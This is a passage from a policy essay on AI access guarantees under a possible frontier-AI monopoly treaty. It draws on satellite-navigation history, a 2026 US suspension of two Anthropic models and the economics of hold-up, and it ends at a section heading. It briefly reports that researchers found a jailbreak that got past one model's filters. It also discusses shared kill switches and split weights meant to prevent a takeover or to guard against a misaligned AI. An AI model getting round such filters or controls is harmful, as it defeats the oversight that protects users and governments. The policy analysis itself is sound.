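The United States developed GPS for its armed forces. In September 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed off course, the Reagan administration promised to let civilian aircraft use the signals for free once the system was ready. Receivers use the signals without sending anything back, so the United States has no list of users and cannot easily exclude any one of them.

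The United States could, however, make the civilian GPS signal less accurate for everyone who used it. Under a policy called selective availability, its military added errors that could put a civilian user's position off by about 100 metres, while military receivers corrected for them. In 1994 the United States assured the International Civil Aviation Organization that it intended to keep the civilian signal free for the foreseeable future and expected to give at least six years' notice before ending it. A 1996 presidential policy promised to stop the deliberate errors within ten years.

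President Clinton ended the deliberate errors in civilian GPS signals worldwide on 1 May 2000. The White House promised civilians up to ten times better accuracy, but added that the United States had developed the ability to deny GPS signals in a particular region when its security was at risk.

The European Commission had proposed Galileo, a rival to GPS, in February 1999. It argued in a policy paper that Europe should not rely entirely on a foreign military system for transport and other essential services, and should have a share of the growing market for satellite navigation. European transport ministers approved development in March 2002, almost two years after GPS became more accurate. Despite that improvement, the American government could still change the service whenever it chose, which was the underlying complaint.

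Independence from GPS was expensive and slow to achieve. The Commission had expected private investors to pay much of the cost, but negotiations collapsed in 2007 and public money had to replace theirs. EU regulations set aside about €3.4 billion for 2007 to 2013, €7.1 billion for 2014 to 2020 and €9.0 billion for 2021 to 2027. These budgets total €19.5 billion and include a smaller system that improves the accuracy of GPS over Europe. Galileo began offering services in December 2016. When it failed for almost a week in July 2019, most users hardly noticed because their receivers could still use GPS.

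A partner can lose access too. Britain had contributed about £1.2 billion to Galileo by its own estimate, but it lost its place in the encrypted service for governments and armed forces when it left the European Union. The British government studied building its own system and abandoned the idea in 2020, when cost estimates ran to several billion pounds. Britain continued to rely on GPS, including the American military signals it receives as an ally. Like Iran's stake in Eurodif, Britain's contribution did not guarantee access after a political break.

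China began work on its own system, BeiDou, in 1994. In a 2016 white paper, the government gave national security and economic development as its reasons. BeiDou served China from 2000, the Asia-Pacific region from 2012 and the whole world from 2020. China has not published a full account of the cost, and press estimates start at about $9 billion. China also joined Galileo in 2003 and pledged €200 million, but the Europeans kept it out of the security-related work and it focused on BeiDou.

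Many accounts of BeiDou begin with stories of denied service. In 1993 the United States suspected that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons, and Chinese sources say the Americans cut off the ship's GPS. In another story, China lost track of two missiles during the 1996 Taiwan Strait crisis because the United States had interfered with the signal. Indian accounts claim that the United States refused India GPS data during the 1999 Kargil conflict with Pakistan, and India later built a regional system. The American government has not publicly confirmed any of these stories. The first is hard to reconcile with how GPS works, because the satellites cannot deny service to a single ship, although a nearby transmitter could jam its receiver. The stories may still have influenced decisions, since a government planning for war has to consider whether a supplier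 could deny service, even if it has never done so.

### Who built a rival, and what it took

Most states never built a rival system. More than 100 joined Intelsat, almost every country uses GPS, and only a handful can launch a satellite. For a state with little money and few engineers, the shared service was much better than anything it could have built alone.

The states that built rivals had the money and skill, and they usually both feared that the supplier would interrupt the service or attach conditions and wanted the jobs, exports and expertise that came with building. A lower price could not remove either reason. Europe spent billions to duplicate a free service from its main military ally, with which it was on good terms. Better access to AI models might therefore do little to stop a capable state from wanting to build its own.

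| Shared service | Condition on users | Rival | Decision to build | First service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | Members had to consult before building a separate system | Eutelsat | 1971 | 1983 |
| American launches | No communications satellite that competed with Intelsat without its approval | Ariane | 1973 | 1979 (first flight) |
| GPS | None for civilian signals | Galileo | 2002 | 2016 |
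| GPS | None for civilian signals | BeiDou | 1994 | 2000 in China, 2020 worldwide |

None of these services came with an enforced ban on building. The launch conditions came closest, and they kept Symphonie out of commercial use, but Europe remained free to develop a rocket. A state therefore gave up very little by accepting a shared service, because it could start its own programme whenever it lost confidence in the supplier. The popularity of Intelsat and GPS shows that states like good access, but it is weak evidence about how many would have signed if they had also had to promise never to build satellites.

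Europe and China also kept using the American services while they worked on replacements, which took 6 to 14 years to provide even initial service. A state that broke with an AI consortium would probably lose its access at once, and the consortium would try to stop it from building frontier AI.

The possibility of rivals may have improved the shared services. The United States removed the deliberate errors from GPS while Europe was planning Galileo, although it had promised to do so before the European Commission proposed Galileo. Intelsat's members got lower prices once customers could go elsewhere. A permanent AI monopoly would remove this pressure.

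Governments could tolerate rival satellite navigation systems because the extra systems did relatively little harm. An ordinary phone now combines signals from GPS, Galileo and BeiDou, so its owner is better protected if one of them fails. Supporters of an AI monopoly believe that every additional builder of frontier AI makes a catastrophe more likely. If they are right, the consortium could not accept a dissatisfied state's rival project the way the United States eventually accepted Galileo, by agreeing on compatible signals.

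## How access to frontier AI models has been granted and withdrawn

Most governments and companies that use a frontier model rent it from an American company. In 2026 the US government began to influence whom these American suppliers could serve, and in June one of its orders took two of the best models offline for everyone. These events are the best available evidence of how dependable hosted access is when one government can stop it, although they did not test an access guarantee, because the United States had no treaty duty to supply anyone.

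### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early use of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. The programme, Project Glasswing, let them repair the flaws before attackers had similar tools. When Anthropic planned to add 70 more that spring, the White House objected. It cited national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough compute to serve both its existing users and the government.

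After several more weeks of talks, Anthropic announced on 2 June that about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries would join Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Most provided critical infrastructure, such as power, water or communications. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a *Financial Times* list that includes France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, all on good terms with Washington.

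On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Selected Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, and the public received Fable 5, the same model with filters that blocked help with hacking and other dangerous subjects. At 5.21 pm Washington time that Friday, Anthropic received an order to stop any foreign national from using either version. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic.

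The order was an export control, which governments normally apply to goods such as weapons and advanced chips. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) describes it as the first to target specific AI models. In a letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying the models abroad or to foreigners in the United States, and threatened penalties. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

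The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's filters. An administration official gave two further reasons in Axios' *Scoop* of 12 June 2026: Anthropic had refused a request to pause the release, and the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, which might take a few weeks.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the letter contained no details and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. It called the jailbreak narrow and said that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It agreed that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

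Some observers suspected that an earlier dispute had motivated the order. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, recalls that President Trump had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models in February, after the company tried to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Others thought that Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its models were. Nobody has shown that the dispute caused the order, but foreign customers, who had no part in the dispute, had no way to find out.

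The government restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and agencies on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), tests had shown that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had nevertheless trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

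Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help with testing, a significant amount of compute and advance copies of its reports on misuse. Foreign customers had also lost the service but took no part in these talks. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) pointed out that the Commerce Department could withdraw access again whenever it chose.

Fable 5 was offline for about 19 days. Cloud companies often promise 99.9 per cent uptime, which allows less than nine hours of downtime a year, and this suspension lasted about fifty times as long. The suspension did limited damage because the models were three days old and few users could have come to rely on them. The same order would have been much more serious against a model that had been used to run hospitals for two years.

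Foreign users also had some accidental protection because Anthropic could not tell them from Americans. The order therefore hurt American customers too, who had their own reasons to want it lifted. Once the government could name the organisations it trusted, it restored Mythos 5 to American ones first. A consortium that checked every user's identity, as it might have to do to prevent misuse, could cut off one country without affecting anyone else, and that country would have fewer allies in its complaint.

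### What the allies asked for at the G7

Leaders of the Group of Seven (G7), a club of rich democracies, met in Evian, France, three days after the order. Fortune (2026) quoted Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies as saying that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset" about unequal access. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reported that the leaders discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. According to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*, the talks were mainly with Lutnick, on the sidelines of a dinner, and the partners could be countries or companies.

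The allies wanted the models for defence against cyberattacks. According to The National (2026), they also argued that sharing innovations among partners would help keep China from catching up. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reported that on the last day the leaders promised closer coordination on advanced AI but were still discussing the exemption.

Some of America's closest and richest allies met its president and commerce secretary in person and left without a firm promise of access. The controls ended two weeks later, after Anthropic and the US government settled the matter between themselves. Most recipient states would have less influence over a consortium than Germany or Japan has in Washington.

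The allies did not break with the United States over this. The European Union and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies for AI, at about the same time. A Commission spokesperson said that the EU could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber while it sought access to Mythos, but that its laws were "not up for negotiation". Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that partners should help set the controls instead of having them imposed. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which the agency could not use.

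### How Washington chose trusted partners

The June order was one of four restrictions on access to American AI in less than six months. Their legal forms differed considerably.

| Restriction | Form | Effect | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export control | Every user lost both models | About 19 days for Fable 5 |
| GPT-5.6 | Request to OpenAI | All but about 20 organisations had to wait | 13 days |
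| New models for British testers | Request to OpenAI and Anthropic | Britain's testers had to wait for an American review | 17 days between press reports of the request and of its reversal |
| Advanced chips used remotely | Licensing rule | Chinese companies may lose computing power abroad | In force since 19 November |

The second began while Fable 5 was still offline. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. KEYT quoted a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer". *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* put the number of approved organisations at around 20.

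OpenAI agreed but objected publicly. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it said that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, cyber defenders and partners abroad. The model went on general release on 9 July, after further government tests. In Axios' *Scoop* of 8 July 2026, a White House official denied that there had been any approval: "No such permission is required or granted." An excluded customer would find it hard to appeal if the government denies having made a decision.

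The official was relying on an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. The order bars compulsory licences for releasing AI models. Instead, it invites developers to give the government access to an advanced model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the period was reportedly 90 days until companies lobbied against it.

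In practice the government's role seems to have grown beyond early testing. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) cites a July CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the lists of partners in their cybersecurity programmes. The White House said participation was voluntary, and CNBC's two sources disagreed.

Officials went over the finished framework with companies on 4 August but did not plan to publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* of 4 August 2026, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either term. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that nobody outside the process knew who would count as a trusted partner, or whether any foreign government could.

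The IAEA's fuel bank is a better model for a treaty in this respect because its five conditions are published. In August, a state that wanted to become a trusted partner for AI could not find out whether it was allowed to apply. Nothing forced the United States to be clearer, because its arrangement with its own companies was voluntary. An access guarantee that used a phrase such as "trusted partners" or "good standing" without defining it would leave recipients with much the same uncertainty.

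Even some of Trump's supporters doubted the policy. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, warned that restricting access would put America's lead at risk, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Chatham House argues that such restrictions cannot fully stop the technology from spreading, and that holding back a finished model does not slow development of the next one.

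### Britain's early access

Britain had an unusually strong claim to be a trusted partner. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests new models for dangerous abilities, and leading companies had voluntarily let it do so before release. It had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. The institute's findings help companies fix their models, so Britain had something to offer in return for access. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that outside testers will need more access as models improve.

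In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. An official told Politico that the White House made the request "because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute and offered it only to some American organisations.

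The British government avoided criticising either Washington or Anthropic. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release only the week before, and that no country could tackle such risks alone. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had withdrawn its request, so companies could again share models early. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately responded to questions about the reversal.

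British users lost no public model in this dispute, so it is weaker evidence about everyday access than the June suspension. In both June and September, though, American officials wanted to secure their own systems before foreigners could use a new model. Any government hosting a consortium would be tempted to do the same, and a short delay could be reasonable if the model could break into power grids or banks. But a partner that waits while the host repairs its systems stays exposed for longer, so a treaty that allows such delays should give every member and recipient the same time to prepare.

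### Computing power rented abroad

A government can also restrict access to the computers other countries use to build and run their own models. Chinese companies had used Nvidia chips without importing them by renting them in overseas data centres. Since 19 November, an American rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

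*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. Slower releases would also affect people elsewhere who use Moonshot's models as an alternative to American ones.

Unlike the June order, the rule is aimed at a rival of the United States and has no announced end. It matters to recipient states because it applies in third countries, where a data centre may have a local owner, staff and customers and still depend on an American licence for its chips. A regional computing centre built under an AI treaty could face the same problem, so its members would need a licence that the exporting government could not later narrow.

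### Where other governments looked for alternatives

After the suspension, foreign governments could reduce their dependence mainly by negotiating better terms with Washington, using Chinese models or building their own. Most did some of each. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs for the Canadian AI company Cohere, told Axios that governments would work with American suppliers where they could and "build around what we can't".

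States could already turn to China, whose companies publish the weights of many of their models and sell hosted access cheaply. An open Chinese model running on a state's own machines would have kept working through the June suspension, and Washington could not have recalled it. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang had also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably based in Shanghai, which China presented as a way to share AI with developing countries.

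No treaty commits China to publishing its next model either, and its companies can decide to withhold weights, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max in 2025. A state that switches to a Chinese company's hosted service also becomes dependent on Beijing instead of Washington. States benefit from having both suppliers, because the two are unlikely to cut off the same customer at the same time.

Many African developers probably choose Chinese models more because of cost than for fear of an American order. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people elsewhere, and pointed to its free chatbot, its open licence and promotion with partners such as Huawei. A small company in Nairobi or Lagos earns local currency, while American suppliers usually charge in dollars. It can also train an open-weight model further on Swahili or Yoruba and run it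 where connections are poor. American models still attract developers who need the best performance. These developers choose a supplier for each job, and an access guarantee would have to be cheap and adaptable to be worth more to them than being able to choose.

Several governments were supporting national models before June. South Korea selected five teams to build them in August 2025, and Switzerland released an open model called Apertus the following month. India sent the founder of Sarvam AI, which is developing models for Indian languages, to the Evian summit. The suspension strengthened the case for such projects. In August the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) argued that Britain should rethink its use of foreign models in critical infrastructure because the United States had shown that it could withdraw them, but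 warned that sovereign control of AI was a complex problem.

National models are so far a poor substitute for frontier models. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) observed at the time of the summit that foreign leaders wanted "tech sovereignty" but could not ignore the leading models. A modest national model can still keep essential services running during an interruption in access, which may be enough to justify its cost.

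A monopoly treaty could forbid even this. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words in the training data. The largest version of Apertus has 70 billion weights and learned from about 15 trillion tokens, so it took roughly

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is about six times MAGIC's limit, so Switzerland could not have trained the model under MAGIC, but it is far below Forethought's limit. A government that wants a national model as insurance should therefore settle the compute limit before it accepts a promise of access.

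### The same order under a monopoly

In June a company that lost access to Fable 5 could switch the same evening to Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7. These models came from three companies in two countries and were good enough for much ordinary work. Under a monopoly, every current frontier model would come from the consortium, and an order withdrawing access could cover its older hosted models as easily as its newest. If it covered them all, recipient states would have only the models already on their own machines, which would fall further behind each year.

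Competition probably also helped to shorten the suspension. Anthropic was preparing to go public, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes a tight race with OpenAI to do so. Every day offline gave Anthropic's customers a reason to leave, so the company had a strong incentive to satisfy the government quickly. A consortium with no rival would lose some income during an interruption, but its customers would have to come back.

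Under a treaty, recipient states, unlike Anthropic's foreign customers, could demand the evidence for an order, insist on notice and claim a remedy. Refusing them would also do the consortium more political damage. The American decisions of 2026 are not evidence of how much a treaty would help, because no government had promised to supply anyone. Tarapur is better evidence, because fuel deliveries stopped there despite a signed agreement. India could turn to France, but a recipient of frontier AI would have no second supplier.

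## Making the access guarantee costly to break

A recipient state with no second supplier depends on the consortium having good reasons to keep its promise. The state risks what economists call hold-up, in which a supplier changes the terms after the buyer has given up its alternatives, and the buyer has to accept them.

### How hold-up works

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) uses the example of a printing press to explain hold-up. A printer installs a press for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day and paying off the machine takes $4,000, so the printer just breaks even. Once the press is in place, the next-best customer would pay only $3,500. The publisher can find an excuse to cut the payment to just above $3,500, and the printer will have to accept.

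A printer that owns the press can also pressure the publisher by threatening to withdraw it. Even an illegal threat works against a daily newspaper, because the newspaper cannot miss an edition and a court would act too late to prevent the damage. Klein and colleagues suggest that this is why newspapers generally own their presses, while book publishers, who can wait, generally don't. A state that uses hosted AI in its hospitals and power grid is as vulnerable as the newspaper, because it cannot wait for a court to restore access.

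Williamson (2009) points out in *Transaction Cost Economics* that a buyer may have many possible suppliers before signing a contract and very few afterwards, because it has since made investments that would be worth much less with another supplier. A recipient state would likewise have few alternatives once it had built its software around the consortium's models and laid off its own AI researchers.

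Suppose access is worth $12 billion a year to a state, which pays $4 billion for it and so gains $8 billion. At signing, the state could gain $6 billion a year from its own programme or another supplier, so the consortium could extract at most another $2 billion a year before the state left. Ten years later, the state has closed its programme and could fall back only on old open-weight models, worth $1 billion a year. The consortium could now extract another $7 billion a year for the same service. It could demand money, a military base or a vote at the United Nations.

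Companies often solve the problem by merging. In 1919 General Motors agreed to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years. The agreement protected Fisher's investment in new machines but left General Motors unable to buy them elsewhere. Klein and colleagues say the contract's price formula and compulsory arbitration failed to prevent a quarrel, and General Motors bought the rest of Fisher in 1926. Ronald Coase, whose work inspired this field, later disputed that Fisher had exploited General Motors. A recipient state could not solve the problem so easily, because a minority share in the consortium would give it no more control than Iran had over Eurodif.

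### When the consortium would keep its word

A supplier that cheats loses the customer's future business. Klein and colleagues conclude that the supplier will honor the contract as long as that business is worth more than the gain from cheating, even if no court can enforce it.

Let *v* be what the consortium gains each year from an honest relationship with one recipient, including payments, goodwill and the state's restraint. Let *g* be the one-time gain from cutting the state off, or from extorting a concession by threatening to. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value today of a dollar due next year. Cheating costs the consortium δ*v* next year, δ²*v* the year after, and so on, which adds up to δ*v*/(1 − δ). The consortium therefore keeps its word as long as

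δ*v*/(1 − δ) ≥ *g*.

If the interest rate is 5 per cent and the arrangement has a 5 per cent chance each year of collapsing for some other reason, δ is 0.95 ÷ 1.05, or about 0.9. Future cooperation is then worth nine times *v*. The table continues the example above, with invented values in billions of dollars.

| Situation | *v* | *g* | Value of future cooperation | Result | Lowest δ that would be enough |
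|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At signing | 3 | 2 | 27 | Keeps its word | 0.40 |
| Ten years later, with the state's programme closed | 2 | 7 | 18 | Keeps its word | 0.78 |
| The same, with a large AI lead | 1 | 30 | 9 | Breaks it | 0.97 |

In the last row, the consortium's models have moved so far ahead that access is worth $35 billion a year, so the threat to remove it is worth much more. Meanwhile *v* has fallen, because the consortium could use the same chips more profitably itself and the state's promise not to build is worth little now that the state could no longer catch up. Even if everyone were certain that the treaty would last for ever, 5 per cent interest alone would keep δ at about 0.95, so confidence in the treaty would not solve this.

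Permanence does have the advantage that the treaty has no set final year. In an agreement with a known end date, the supplier has nothing to lose by breaking its promise in the last year, and Klein and colleagues show that this can undermine the agreement in every earlier year too. But even under a permanent treaty, a consortium that expected to need nothing from recipients soon would behave as if it were in the last year.

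The gain from cutting a state off also rises sharply in a crisis, such as a war or a shortage of chips. If the chance of a crisis severe enough to make a cutoff worthwhile is 2 per cent each year, the chance of at least one is about 45 per cent over thirty years (1 − 0.98^30) and 64 per cent over fifty.

The model assumes that the supplier compares future sales with a one-time gain. Congress made no such comparison before it stopped the fuel for Tarapur, and neither did the officials who suspended Fable 5 in June 2026. Safeguards must therefore also slow decisions that a government makes in haste or by mistake.

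### Seven ways to secure the promise

A treaty can add a penalty, *P*, for breaking the guarantee, which changes the condition to δ*v*/(1 − δ) + *P* ≥ *g*. With a large AI lead, *P* would have to be at least $21 billion in the example, or $42 billion if the consortium thought it had a 50% chance of avoiding the penalty. Other safeguards reduce *g* by making a cut-off less damaging to the recipient.

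Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, compares such safeguards to exchanging hostages. The idea is very old. Williamson mentions in the later lecture that Mesopotamian rulers of about 1750 BC called down curses on themselves in case they broke a treaty.

| Safeguard | Does the technology exist in 2026? | Who could defeat it | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference centres in many countries | Yes | The consortium, by building spare capacity | States that host more capacity than they use |
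| Shared shutdown switches | Only crude versions | The government that controls the site | States that could withstand retaliation |
| Weights split among members | For stored files, but not for running frontier models | Whoever controls the machines that run the model | States that hold the pieces |
| Reserve model held by a neutral party | Yes, though strong seals need more research | The host government, or a thief | All states |
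| Release of weights on breach | Yes | A holder who is unwilling to release them | All states in theory |
| Arbitration with automatic penalties | Yes | A government that can freeze the money | All states |
| Control of chip-making inputs | Yes | The United States, through its own controls | The few states that have it, and their partners |

### Data centres and shutdown switches

Hosting inference centres gives recipient states bargaining power only if closing those centres would reduce the capacity available to consortium members. Suppose recipients use 20 per cent of total capacity and also host 20 per cent. If the consortium cuts them off and they close their centres in response, members still have the 80 per cent they used before. If recipients host 30 per cent, closing their centres leaves members with 70 per cent, an eighth less than before.

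The consortium could avoid this loss by building spare centres at home, so the treaty would have to set the share of centres that recipient states host. Small states with little electricity would probably have to share regional centres. Forethought proposes putting half of the project's compute outside the United States, but none of it in recipient states.

Forethought would also give the leaders of all nine founding members access to kill switches at the data centres, in case the United States tried to take over the project. A recipient with a switch could not restore its own service but could threaten to stop everyone else's. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a version in which each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI compute by withholding an operating licence. They expect that states that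 are behind would use this power mainly as leverage in negotiations.

A small state could hardly threaten to shut down other countries' hospitals without inviting severe retaliation. The risk of a wrongful shutdown also rises with the number of states that hold a switch. If each holder had a 1 per cent chance a year of using its switch wrongly, the yearly chance of at least one wrongful shutdown would be 9 per cent with nine holders and 63 per cent with a hundred. Requiring several states to act together would reduce this risk, but a small state would then need allies.

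Engineers have not yet built a reliable switch of this kind. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* judged that off switches inside chips still needed research, and that nobody had designed in detail one that required several governments to agree. It cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) leaves open who should hold an international off switch and how to protect it from hackers or a misaligned AI. Several countries could post guards at an ordinary circuit breaker today, but the host government could remove them.

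Recipients might gain more from controlling what happens by default. If the licences for their chips renewed automatically unless a panel voted to stop them, the states that wanted a cut-off would need to win a majority. Aarne and Petrie suggest building rules into the chips that could change only if all or most participating governments signed the change. A state that makes its own chips could still leave the arrangement by making chips without these rules, but the other states would have time to react. The chips would also need casings that could resist "even highly-motivated nation states", according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025).

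### Split weights

Cryptographers can divide the key to an encrypted file into nine pieces so that any six unlock it and any five reveal nothing. Forethought's rule that two-thirds of the founders must agree to decrypt the weights could work this way. If nine founders each held one piece, any four could stop the others from unlocking a new copy. This helps prevent a takeover, but a veto cannot force anyone to give a recipient state access. Ordinary machines also need the weights in readable form to run the model, so the government that controls the building could keep those machines running.

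Some researchers are trying to split the running model as well. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a method in which each participant runs only part of a model, and the parts keep changing so that pieces taken at different times don't fit together. If the participants were in different countries, the computation for each word of an answer would have to travel between them. If each circuit took 0.3 seconds, a user would get about three words a second.

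Another method keeps the data encrypted throughout the calculation. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) reports a test in which the result could be read only if every site helped decrypt it. The result matched that of an ordinary calculation almost exactly, but the test used a small statistical model of patients' survival, which needs far less computation than a frontier AI model. Requiring every site to help with decryption would also let any one of them block the result.

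Recipients would benefit most if they could unlock a copy of the model without the consortium's consent. The treaty could allow this by giving them and a neutral body enough pieces of the key between them. The consortium would then have to trust both with the whole model, which it is more likely to do if the model is an older one.

### A reserve model

A neutral body could keep a recent model ready for any state that the consortium cut off, much as the IAEA's fuel bank holds nuclear fuel for states that lose their supply. Companies similarly deposit software with an escrow agent, who releases it to customers if the supplier fails.

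Besides the weights, the neutral body would need chips, electricity, trained staff and a host country that could resist pressure from consortium members. It might still need an American export licence to get the chips. Independent testers should run the stored model regularly so that the consortium could not deposit an inferior one, and recipients should practise by switching some real services to the stored model for a day each year. If recipients normally use 20 per cent of the consortium's inference capacity, and essential services account for a tenth of that, the neutral body would need capacity equal to only 2 per cent of the consortium's to keep those services running.

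The consortium would be more willing to deposit a limited model, such as a small one distilled to match its best model of two years earlier. If prices keep falling five- to tenfold a year, as they have recently, the small model would cost 1% to 4% as much to use as the original did when it was new.

Like the older sealed models discussed earlier, such a model would keep essential services running but would soon leave a country's companies and cyber defences behind. It would still strengthen the recipient's bargaining position, perhaps enough to make a cut-off unprofitable. In the example with a large AI lead, losing access cost the state $30 billion a year. If the reserve preserved two-thirds of that value, the consortium could extract at most $10 billion by threatening a cut-off. Because future cooperation is worth $9 billion to the consortium, the penalty needed to deter such a threat would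 fall from $21 billion to $1 billion.

Small states would benefit as much as large ones because they would receive the service under a published rule, without having to threaten anyone. The main danger is theft of the model weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes defending weights against the most capable attackers as one of the hardest problems in AI security. It treats secure hardware for storing weights as still a subject for research, but suggests that such hardware could eventually support international commitments on access.

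### Releasing weights after a breach

A harsher clause would have the neutral party publish the consortium's current weights if supply stopped. The consortium would have a lot to fear from this, because publication would be easy and would end the monopoly at once. But it would also give criminals and hostile governments the capability that the monopoly exists to contain. The consortium could reasonably doubt that the neutral party would expose the whole world to that danger because one state had lost its service in a dispute over price.

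Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* recounts a case from twelfth-century England. King Stephen took John Marshal's son William hostage to guarantee that John would keep an agreement. John instead used the time to prepare for a siege. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he could have more sons. Stephen could not bring himself to kill William.

Making the release automatic would remove the doubt, but a cut cable or a cyberattack could trigger it by accident. Anyone who wanted the weights would also have a reason to cause an interruption. Publishing only an old model would be safer but would deter the consortium less.

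A safer approach is to give recipients a sealed copy of a model in advance, so that nobody has to carry out a threat. Aarne and Petrie envisage sending models to other states' secured chips. The sender could not take the models back, and the recipients could use them privately. The consortium would again want to supply an older model, in case someone broke the seal.

The treaty could also release an injured state from its promise not to build frontier AI. The consortium would find this threat easier to believe, because the state would be acting in its own interest. But most states would need years to build anything and could not buy the chips, so the clause would deter the consortium only if the injured state was already fairly capable or chip-making countries had promised to supply it.

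### Arbitration and automatic penalties

Fines punish the consortium without spreading anything dangerous. Its members could deposit money outside their own territory, and an arbitration panel could use it to pay any state that lost access. Klein and colleagues mention compulsory arbitration and bonds as common ways to avoid slow and expensive lawsuits.

The payments would have to start before the panel ruled, because a decision two years after a cut-off would come too late. Independent meters could trigger them as soon as the service fell below an agreed level, and the receiving state would repay the money if the panel later found the suspension justified. A $21 billion penalty spread over 100 days is $210 million a day. The meters should also measure answer quality, since a supplier that wants better terms could degrade the answers and blame a technical fault. Klein and colleagues note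 that a printer could pretend the press had broken down, and the publisher would find this hard to disprove.

None of this needs new technology, but someone has to hold the deposit. A government could freeze money held in its country's banks, as Western governments did with about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022, so it would be safer to spread the deposit among banks in several countries, including recipient states. The members that voted for the cut-off should pay the penalty, because if it came out of the consortium's profits, recipients with a share in those profits would pay part of their own compensation.

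A deposit also protects small states better than a right to retaliate. Antigua and Barbuda won a case at the World Trade Organization against American limits on online gambling. In 2007 arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, but the United States kept the limits.

### Control of chip-making inputs

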